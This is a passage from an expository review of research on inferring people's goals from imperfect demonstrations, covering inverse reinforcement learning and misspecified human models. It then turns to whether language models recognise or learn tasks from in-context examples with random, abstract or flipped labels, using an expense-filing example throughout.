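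Suppose the expense worker has only two categories, and always files train tickets under travel and taxis under meals. The company wants both under travel. The worker wants to follow the company's rules, but believes that taxis count as meals. The last row of the table gives the true explanation, but the explanations in the other three rows predict the same filing.

| Explanation | Value of the category the worker picks | Value of the other category | How the worker chooses | What an assistant serving that goal would do |
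|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goal $R$ | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | File as the worker does |
| Anti-rational, with goal $-R$ | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Put trains under meals and taxis under travel |
| No goal, fixed habits | 0 | 0 | Ignores the values | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Wants both under travel, wrong about taxis | 1 for trains, 0 for taxis | 0 for trains, 1 for taxis | Takes the higher value, except with taxis | Put both under travel |

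When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The first three explanations need only a few lines more than the policy's program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. For the rational one, the extra lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and then pick the action with the highest reward.

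The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to reproduce the filing and also specify which parts are mistakes. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives another explanation of the same filing that is almost the same length as the true one, since adding two minus signs takes very little code. The no-goal explanation is still among the simplest when simplicity is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

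If a learner can't rule out any goal, then whatever policy it chooses, there is some goal under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any goal.

Opposite goals can sometimes explain the same action without a bizarre planner. In another of their examples, Alice has a full house at poker and must call or fold. She would call if she wanted to win money and thought her hand was better than Bob's. She would also call if she wanted to flatter Bob by letting him win and took his confident play as a sign that he had the better hand.

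### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns a learner that assumes only that simple explanations are better. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair", because a few further assumptions may be enough. People often agree about what someone was trying to do, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, since they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour.

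The argument about simplicity also has a gap, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has fully defined. The claim that the true explanation is longer than the others is a conjecture, supported by examples of how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details. Even if the conjecture is false, the rival explanation with the opposite goal remains.

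The theorem also covers only behaviour, not what goes on inside the person. If Alice were a computer program, a reader who knew what its variables meant could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies if we ask the expense worker about taxis, since an answer is more behaviour. But learning from the answer requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say, which is much easier to accept than a full theory of their mistakes.

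### Planners who stop thinking early

One response is to assume a particular model of human error. The noisy-rationality model adds randomness to a person's choice of action, but many mistakes happen earlier, in the planning. For example, someone who locks themselves out of the house failed to think far enough ahead to remember the key, rather than choosing the wrong action at random.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person as a planner with a limited budget for thinking. The simulated person repeats four steps:

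1. Draw a budget at random, which is the number of possible situations to consider before acting. With the usual settings, medium budgets are the most likely.
2. Search ahead from the present situation. The chance of exploring situation $s$ next is proportional to $\exp(-f(s)/T)$, where $f(s)$ is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal, and $T$ sets how random the search is.
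3. When the budget runs out, carry out the partial plan that leads to the last situation explored.
4. Plan again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

Sequential inverse plan search infers a person's goal from their behaviour. It keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed move, it extends any plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It drops unlikely guesses but can bring back a discarded goal if it becomes plausible again. Unlike many earlier methods, it doesn't have to work out a complete solution for every possible goal in advance.

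One test was a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. In one run, the agent uses its first key on a door near the blue gem when it should have collected two other keys first, and it can no longer reach the gem. The algorithm still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a planner that wanted it and thought only a few steps ahead would act the same way.

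Eight people in a pilot study judged the agent's goal in ten such runs. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's and at 0.51 with those of a noisy-rationality method. In a run where the agent turned back for a second key, the noisy-rationality method kept favouring the wrong gem because it treats turning back as a random reversal of earlier moves.

The accuracy results are closer. Three-quarters of the way through each run, the algorithm ranked the right gem first in 74 percent of the maze problems. The standard noisy-rationality method did so in 33 percent, no better than guessing, because its calculations had not converged. A version with advance access to the runs did so in 80 percent. Much of the algorithm's practical advantage therefore comes from needing less computation. The algorithm was also right in 79 percent of maze problems when five people controlled the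 agent.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of error to this model. At each step, the person may swap the goal for a similar one and later swap it back, for example by trying to spell "paer" instead of "pear" with lettered blocks. The person may also do something other than the planned action, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

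The model's inferences correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87 in the maze (18 people after exclusions) and 0.86 in a task where an agent spelled one of five words (27 people after exclusions). These correlations were higher than those for noisy rationality or for versions of the model with one kind of error removed. When the agent stacked "paer", people recognised "pear" straight away, but the noisy-rationality model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Simpler models did slightly better on some types of run, including those where the only mistakes were unintended actions.

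People seem to infer goals even when they can't say exactly what went wrong. In the spelling task, 70 percent of participants noticed a mistake when there was one, but participants correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 percent of the time.

These experiments suggest what some of the shared assumptions might be. They also make the problem easier than usual, because both the people and the models chose from a short list of goals. Every planner in the model is trying to reach a goal on that list, which rules out the anti-rational and no-goal explanations. The model also cannot represent a false belief about the rules. It could explain a taxi fare that the worker misfiled in a hurry, but if the worker put every taxi fare under meals, it would probably infer that they belong there.

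### Learning the errors from data

A learner that assumes the wrong kind of error can draw strange conclusions about what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes every mistake to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

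Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner as well as the goal. They trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's moves from a map and a reward function. The learner can then infer an unknown goal by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward function until the predictions match the demonstrator's actual moves.

They first had to assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because an anti-rational demonstrator with the opposite goal can be just as consistent. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the demonstrator's goal for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they gave it no goals but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the inferred goals together.

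The test used 12 simulated demonstrators on 14 by 14 grids. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six. The table gives the average share of the possible reward that an agent earned by pursuing the inferred goal.

| What the learner assumed about the demonstrator | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
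| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, with many goals known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. When the demonstrator was optimal, the learner with neither assumption predicted moves on new maps with 72 percent accuracy, against 64 percent for the learner that started close to optimal. The learner with neither assumption still got the goal almost completely wrong, so good predictions are not evidence that a learner has inferred the right goal.

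Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the biases was small compared with the loss from planning with a neural network, which is only approximate. A learner that planned exactly earned 98.1 percent from the optimal demonstrator, while the learned planners earned between 86 and 89 percent. Their full results favour learning more than this suggests. Exact planning also did better with all five biased demonstrators that had no noise, but it earned only 8.7 percent with the noisy version of the optimal one. Its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9 percent, well below both learned planners that were given a further assumption.

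These results don't show that the method works on people, who may have different biases in different tasks. The method also needed thousands of demonstrations, far more than a user would paste into a prompt.

### Keeping every goal that fits

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't try to describe how people go wrong. They ask only for a limit on how much each demonstrator's mistakes cost, and keep every reward function that respects all the limits. For each demonstrator $k$, a reward function $r$ must satisfy

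$$\max_{d}\; r^\top d \;-\; r^\top d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k$$

Here $d_k$ measures how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The left side is the reward the demonstrator loses under $r$ compared with the best possible behaviour, and $\epsilon_k$ is the declared limit on that loss. To give the limits a fixed scale, the values in $r$ can't be negative and must add up to 1.

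A simplified example shows how several flawed demonstrators can reveal a rule that none of them follows. Three workers file receipts for taxis, ferries and trains under travel or meals, so there are eight possible rules. The right rule puts all three kinds under travel, but Ana puts taxis under meals, Ben puts ferries there and Carla puts trains there. Someone tells the assistant that each worker gets at most one kind of receipt wrong.

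Ana's filing alone leaves four possible rules: her own, and the three that differ from hers in one place. Adding Ben's leaves two, one with everything under travel and one with taxis and ferries under meals. Carla's filing rules out the second, because under that rule she would have got all three kinds wrong. If all three workers had shared Ana's mistake, the right rule would still be among the four, but the assistant could not tell which one it was.

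The limits must also be fairly tight. If the assistant knew only that each worker got at most two kinds wrong, five rules would fit, including one that puts everything under meals.

Kim and colleagues prove general versions of these points. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of reward functions or leave it unchanged. It is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator does enough that nobody has done before and has a small enough limit:

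$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on new combinations of situation and action, and $|Z|$ is the number of combinations already seen. If the earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations and the new one spends 30 percent of its time on new ones, a limit below 0.015 guarantees progress. The set may still shrink if the limit is higher.

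They also bound how wrong the remaining reward functions can be. Let $d^*$ be the best behaviour under the true goal. For any demonstrator in the data, the loss of $d^*$ under any remaining reward function is at most $\lVert d_k - d^*\rVert_1 + \epsilon_k$. If a demonstrator's behaviour differs from the best by 0.04 and the limit $\epsilon_k$ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.05. The same bound holds for mixtures of demonstrators. Another theorem gives a guarantee even when no demonstrator comes close to the best behaviour. It requires that every badly wrong reward function conflicts with some demonstrator's record, as happened with Ana, Ben and Carla, and that the limits are close to the true losses.

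The limits exclude goals under which the demonstrators would be doing terribly, including many that are opposite to the intended one, but they still allow a reward function that values everything equally, which is much the same as having no goal. Because an agent eventually has to act on some reward function, Kim and colleagues select the remaining one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline.

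In a test of the method on a grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the best behaviour under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy learning, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In another test, a small language model was trained on demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with five. Maximum-entropy learning averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

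All the guarantees require true limits, which the demonstrations alone can't supply. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, which requires some other way to measure it. A limit is still easier to ask for than a theory of error. For example, a manager may know that a worker gets about one claim in twenty wrong without knowing why.

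### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

A learner that correctly models someone's errors can learn more from that person than from a rational demonstrator. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole however large the nearby rewards are, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

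No model of a person will be exactly right, though, and researchers disagree about how much harm a small error does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a lever, a demonstrator can be almost identical to the learner's model in every situation and still lead the learner to a reward function very far from the true one. They construct this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of only the exact actions that appear in the data, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

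They then proved a more hopeful result. Let $\theta$ be the numbers that define the reward function, with $\theta^*$ the true values and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. On average over possible sets of demonstrations,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ measures how far the learner's model is from the person's real behaviour in the situations the person encounters. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that does not.

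The researchers used a game in which players land a spacecraft to check how errors in the learner's model of the player affect the goal it infers. Ten people supplied demonstrations, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the model from a near-perfect player towards one that imitated these people, the error in the inferred landing site fell. They found no point at which a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred goal.

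*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors a learner can tolerate if it has unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfect choices can't tolerate any. One that assumes noisy rationality still finds the best actions as long as the person's most common action in each situation is the best one. This condition makes the difference between slips and systematic errors precise. If the worker files 60 percent of taxis correctly, the assistant will find the right category even if its estimate of the worker's reliability is badly wrong, but it will find the wrong category if the worker files 60 percent incorrectly.

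Other wrong assumptions are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the standard methods guarantee little if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards or how actions change the world. When the distance between two reward functions is measured from 0 to 1, no such learner can guarantee an error below 0.5.

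Some rewards and penalties cancel out and so don't affect behaviour. For example, an agent might get 90 points for entering a room and lose 100 points on leaving it one step later. With a discount of 0.9, a point one step later is worth 0.9 points now, so the penalty is worth 90 and cancels the reward. A learner that assumes this discount can therefore add the pair to its inferred reward without changing any of its predictions. If the person's real discount is 0.91, the penalty is worth 91, and the visit loses 1 point under the inferred reward. If both numbers were a thousand times larger, the visit would lose 1,000 points, although the learner's error about the discount would be the same size.

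Hong and colleagues had reached almost the opposite conclusion, that a small error about the discount causes only a small error in the goal. Skalse and Abate object to how they measure the error. Reversing every sign in a reward function with very small values produces one that is numerically close to the original but ranks all possible behaviour in the opposite order. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and rely on log-concavity without establishing when it holds.

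Much of the disagreement is about which goals the learner considers possible. Skalse and Abate's strongest results allow any reward function, and they are about guarantees, which one bad case is enough to disprove. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, the learner had to find a single number, such as the position of the landing site, so there were few wrong goals it could infer from a small error. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible goals can remove some of the failures. An assistant that considers only a few sensible filing rules is therefore much safer than the worst case suggests, as long as the company's actual rule is one of them.

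## Do language models recognise a known task in the examples or learn a new one?

A robot often starts out knowing little about its task, so it has to learn most of it from the demonstrations. A language model has usually seen the task already in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. That text includes a great many film reviews and probably some expense policies. Eight filed claims in a prompt might teach the model how this company files receipts, or they might only indicate that the task is to file receipts, which the model then does in the usual way. A misfiled taxi receipt does much more harm if the model is learning how to file from the claims.

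### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Each example in their prompts paired an input, such as a sentence of financial news, with a label, such as "positive". They kept the inputs but replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. If a model learns the link between inputs and labels from its examples, random labels should ruin its performance.

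Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely reduced performance. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), and got answers from each in two ways, which they counted as 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most likely to follow the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most likely. They used 26 datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered the performance of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

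Even making every label in the examples wrong often did little harm. MetaICL, a small model with extra training in using examples, kept 92 percent of the benefit of examples in classification tasks and all of it in multiple-choice tasks. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, kept 97 percent of the benefit in multiple-choice tasks, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10 percent.

Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences as well did more damage, and three of the four set-ups the researchers tested lost a further 3 to 16 points. They concluded that examples mostly show a model which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and what format to use.

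However, three of the models using the direct method did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not have made their performance much worse there. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and give those results less weight.

### When correct labels matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a similar test with a different outcome. Its main results come from the direct method on 17 classification datasets, and it scores models by accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues had scored classification by macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. It fits a line through the results:

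$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here $y$ is accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of examples with correct labels. The slope $\beta_1$, called sensitivity, was as high as 0.309 on average, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. On a task with two possible labels, random labels are wrong about half the time, so that slope implies a loss of about 15 points, far more than the average of 2.6 that Min and colleagues found.

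The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On one hate speech dataset the slope was 0.815, and GPT-J's accuracy was about 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. On a few datasets, wrong labels helped slightly.

A second measure gives the share of the examples' benefit that depends on correct labels:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

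Suppose a model scores 50 with no examples, 80 with correctly labelled examples and 70 with randomly labelled ones. Correctly labelled examples add 30 points, and randomising the labels removes 10 of them, so a third of the benefit depends on the labels being right.

Much of the disagreement comes down to the conditions of the test:

| Condition | Effect on sensitivity to wrong labels |
|---|---|
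| Channel method instead of direct | Lower |
| Correcting for the model's bias towards certain labels | Lower |
| A more detailed description of the task in the prompt | Lower |
| More examples, up to 16 | Higher |
| Larger model | Generally higher, levelling off at about 6 billion parameters |
| A task the model can barely do | Lower |

The last row suggests that some of the apparent tolerance of wrong labels was a failure to learn anything from the examples. The effect of a detailed description matters more to someone writing a prompt, because a description that specifies the task leaves the model less to infer from the labels.

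### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, argued that examples help in two distinct ways. In task recognition, a model uses the examples only to identify a task it already knows, and then answers from prior knowledge. In task learning, it picks up the link between inputs and labels from the examples themselves. A model that relies only on recognition satisfies

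$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The left side is the probability of answer $y$ to a new input $x_{\text{test}}$, given the examples as pairs. The right side is the same probability given the inputs and labels without the pairing. If the two are equal, the pairing makes no difference. An assistant of this kind would behave the same way if someone shuffled the eight receipts among the categories.

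Pan and colleagues compared three conditions. For a film review full of praise, they look like this:

| Condition | Label in the example | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "Positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition |
| Abstract | A number such as 1, with no description of the task | Learning |

In the abstract condition, they drew a new assignment of numbers to labels for every prompt, because models already tend to associate 0 with "negative". The 16 classification datasets covered sentiment, toxicity, topic, stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models were GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion).

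With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts included more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the correct ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but it still did worse with abstract labels than with correct ones.

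This explains part of the earlier dispute. The performance gap between correct and random labels is small for small models with few examples, and it widens as model size and the number of examples increase. Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

The conditions don't separate the two abilities perfectly. Models can still learn from random labels, so a large model may learn noise from them and score lower than it would by recognition alone. Abstract labels only rename familiar categories, so a model that matches 1 with praise still relies on what it already knows about praise. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition. In the expense case, using abstract labels is like replacing "travel" with a code such as A7. Learning that dinner taxis belong under meals is harder, because it changes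 which receipts go together.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, give the model a consistent rule to learn, and that rule contradicts what it already knows. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each label and flipped a growing share of the labels, swapping "positive" and "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so with every label flipped, a model that ignored the change would keep its usual accuracy and one that followed it perfectly would score zero.

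The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with no labels flipped to 22.5 percent with all of them flipped, so the model mostly followed the examples. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which reduced accuracy slightly in large models and much more in small ones.

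They concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger. Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. They counted the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a small model because it behaved like one, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. The comparison between Google's PaLM models is better controlled, since these differ only in size. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31 percent. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirms the trend in other model families, with and without chat training.

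Flipped labels are harder to learn than other labels, even for models that can follow them. According to *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models learned the usual labels fastest, arbitrary ones more slowly and flipped ones most slowly. Their accuracy on flipped labels seemed to stop improving, although prompts at the time had no room for more examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did learn flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

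### Training a model to trust its examples

Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as requests. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points, so instruction tuning made it better at learning from examples. But no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance when all the labels were flipped. Instruction tuning had increased the models' reliance on prior knowledge even more than their ability to learn from examples. This may depend on how the model is trained, since text-davinci-002, which readily followed flipped labels, belongs to OpenAI's instruction-trained family.

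Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, suggest that this happens because instruction-tuning prompts typically describe the task and use labels with an obvious meaning, so a model can do well without studying its examples. Their remedy, symbol tuning, removes both clues. They trained Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 datasets with no instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters, so the model could work out the task only from the pairings of inputs and labels.

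This time the researchers scored the answers against the flipped labels, so a higher score means the model followed those labels more closely. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one, although the training had included no flipped labels. But the scores had started far below the level of random guessing, and on average they rose only to about that level. The models followed flipped labels well on only some of the datasets. On ordinary prompts with instructions and normal labels, symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's score by 6.3 points and raised the larger models' scores slightly.

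More direct training also helps. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. A model that only saw examples in its prompt performed very poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the training prompts also contained examples.

### Competition during pretraining

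If recognition and learning are separate abilities, pretraining might improve one while weakening the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues looked for this in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024), using copies of models saved at different points in training. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with abstract ones. They counted it as competition when one rose and the other fell between two copies, each by more than a percentage point. They defined the intensity of competition as the loss divided by the gain, so if recognition gained 4 points and learning lost 2, the intensity was 0.5.

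Models with more intense average competition between task recognition and task learning tended to end up worse at using correctly labelled examples (correlation −0.591). Among the Pythia models, which share a training set-up, larger ones generally had less intense competition. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to develop both abilities. They also combined two saved copies of a model, one best at recognition and one best at learning, and the pair could outperform a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

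The evidence that the two abilities hold each other back is suggestive at best. In some models, competition occurred in more than half of the intervals, but two unrelated scores that fluctuate would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Larger models may show less competition and perform better simply because they are larger. In MiniCPM-2B, accuracy with correct labels rose in 78 percent of the intervals with competition. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives some independent support for the distinction itself by identifying separate circuits for recognising a task and for learning from context, though only in small models trained for the purpose.

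### The same tests on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now several generations old. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With no examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 90.4 percent of the film reviews in one dataset. With eight flipped examples, it gave the true label for 47.4 percent of reviews and the flipped label for 52.6 percent. The flipped examples disrupted its usual answers but did not make it reverse them reliably.

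Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn a flipped meaning from a few examples. The main figure, an "override rate" of exactly zero, does not support this, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures do support a weaker version of the claim. However, each prompt also included an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, and contained at most eight examples, whereas the flipped-label test on GPT-3 and PaLM had used 16 for each label. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion parameters learn flipped labels and improve with more examples. But it measures gains in performance, and a model can improve a lot without reversing most of its answers.

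Small models also tend to give the true label when asked outright for the opposite one. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to return the opposite of a text's sentiment. On three datasets, looking only at texts each model could classify correctly, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still gave the true sentiment 94 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 9 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. Performance did not improve steadily between those sizes, and the 9-billion-parameter model's results depended heavily on the wording. A small model that ignores flipped examples may therefore have a more general difficulty with unusual requests.

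Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, and found that which labels appear in the examples can matter more than whether they are correct. In a task with four animals, three models scored 78 to 92 percent with a balanced set of labels and 45 to 73 percent with random ones. When all eight examples had the same label and it was wrong for the test item, accuracy fell to zero. Liu also used five nonsense words as labels in a simpler task, telling dogs from cats. The models then gave the correct word, "dog", a probability below 0.2 percent, and gave much of the remaining probability to the nonsense words. They behaved as if the labels in the examples were the only permitted answers. If none of the eight expense claims went under travel, such a model might rarely choose travel, even if every claim was filed correctly. Most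 of the models had no chat training, and the standard chat format greatly reduced the effect in one Llama model.

Examples can also push a model to use a skill it already has instead of relying on its expectations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed models pictures such as a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs were visible. Models often answered "two", the normal number for a peacock. With 16 examples, a model with 235 billion parameters improved by 27.2 points on pictures that contradicted its expectations and by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Smaller models improved less, and shuffling the labels made little difference to them. The large model could probably already count legs, and the examples made clear that it should count them instead of recalling the usual number.

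A test of learning must have answers that depend on something the model cannot know beforehand. *AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes such tests for models that process sound. In one, a percussive sound between two spoken digits stood for plus, minus or times, and its meaning changed from one prompt to the next. Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion parameters, scored 34 percent without examples, about the same as guessing, and 98.7 percent with five. When the sum contained two such sounds, it scored 10 percent, no better than guessing. In text, *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can apply new material supplied in the prompt, though this material goes well beyond labelled examples. In February 2026, ten leading models solved 17.2 percent of its tasks on average. The best was GPT-5.1, which is no longer current, with 23.7 percent.

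### Ignoring errors and absorbing them

Suppose the assistant would class taxis as travel based on its general knowledge. The table shows how it would probably file the next taxi receipt using each ability alone.

| What the examples show | Recognition | Learning | What the worker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One taxi under meals by a slip, the rest under travel | Travel | Usually travel | Travel |
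| Every taxi under meals, because the worker has misunderstood the rule | Travel | Meals | Travel |
| Every taxi under meals, because the company has an unusual rule | Travel | Meals | Meals |

Recognising a known task protects the worker from both kinds of mistake, but the assistant would ignore the company's unusual rule. If the assistant learns the task from the examples instead, it follows the rule but also repeats the misunderstanding. The claims in the last two rows are identical, so the assistant can't get both right by giving more or less weight to the examples.

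A single wrong example can mislead a model that has to learn a new task from its examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters tasks they could do only by learning from the examples, such as working out an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words. The researchers then corrupted one example, for instance by multiplying where the others added. This reduced accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and accuracy fell even when the other seven examples were correct. In 81 percent of the arithmetic cases where the corruption turned Qwen3-4B's right answer into a wrong one, the model had used the operation from the corrupted example. A person would probably have dismissed that example as a slip.

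*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) altered the inputs of examples while keeping the answers correct. This could still reduce accuracy substantially, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks.

The experiments with wrong labels also differ in what counts as success. Min and colleagues scored answers against the true labels, so a model did well by ignoring the wrong ones. In the flipped-label test of symbol tuning, ignoring the wrong labels counted as failure. The researchers knew which behaviour they wanted because they had changed the labels themselves, but the model was given only the prompt.

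A model that inferred intent would probably treat random labels and consistently flipped ones differently. Random labels suggest carelessness, so the model would fall back on the labels' usual meanings, whereas a consistent reversal might be deliberate. Small models mostly ignore both. Because they ignore flipped labels too, they aren't showing good judgement when they ignore random ones, although a test with only random labels would suggest that they are.

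A model can also predict someone's labels without being able to state the rule behind them. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, invented 48 rules based on a few attributes, each of which could be low, medium or high. They gave four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled examples of each rule, enough to exclude every other possible rule. The models often labelled new cases accurately but failed to state the whole rule, typically because they included irrelevant attributes or allowed too many levels. Training them to state rules as well as predict labels helped considerably. But if the worker makes the same mistake every time, even a correctly stated rule would include it.

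## How many flawed examples does it take before the error is learned?

Filing a taxi receipt under meals looks like a mistake if it happens once and like a rule if it happens twenty times. One mathematical account of how a language model could tell these apart treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model starts by assigning some tasks a higher probability than others, and each example raises the probability of the tasks that fit it. The account predicts how many wrong examples it takes to outweigh the starting probabilities, although real models follow it only roughly.

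### Examples as evidence about the task

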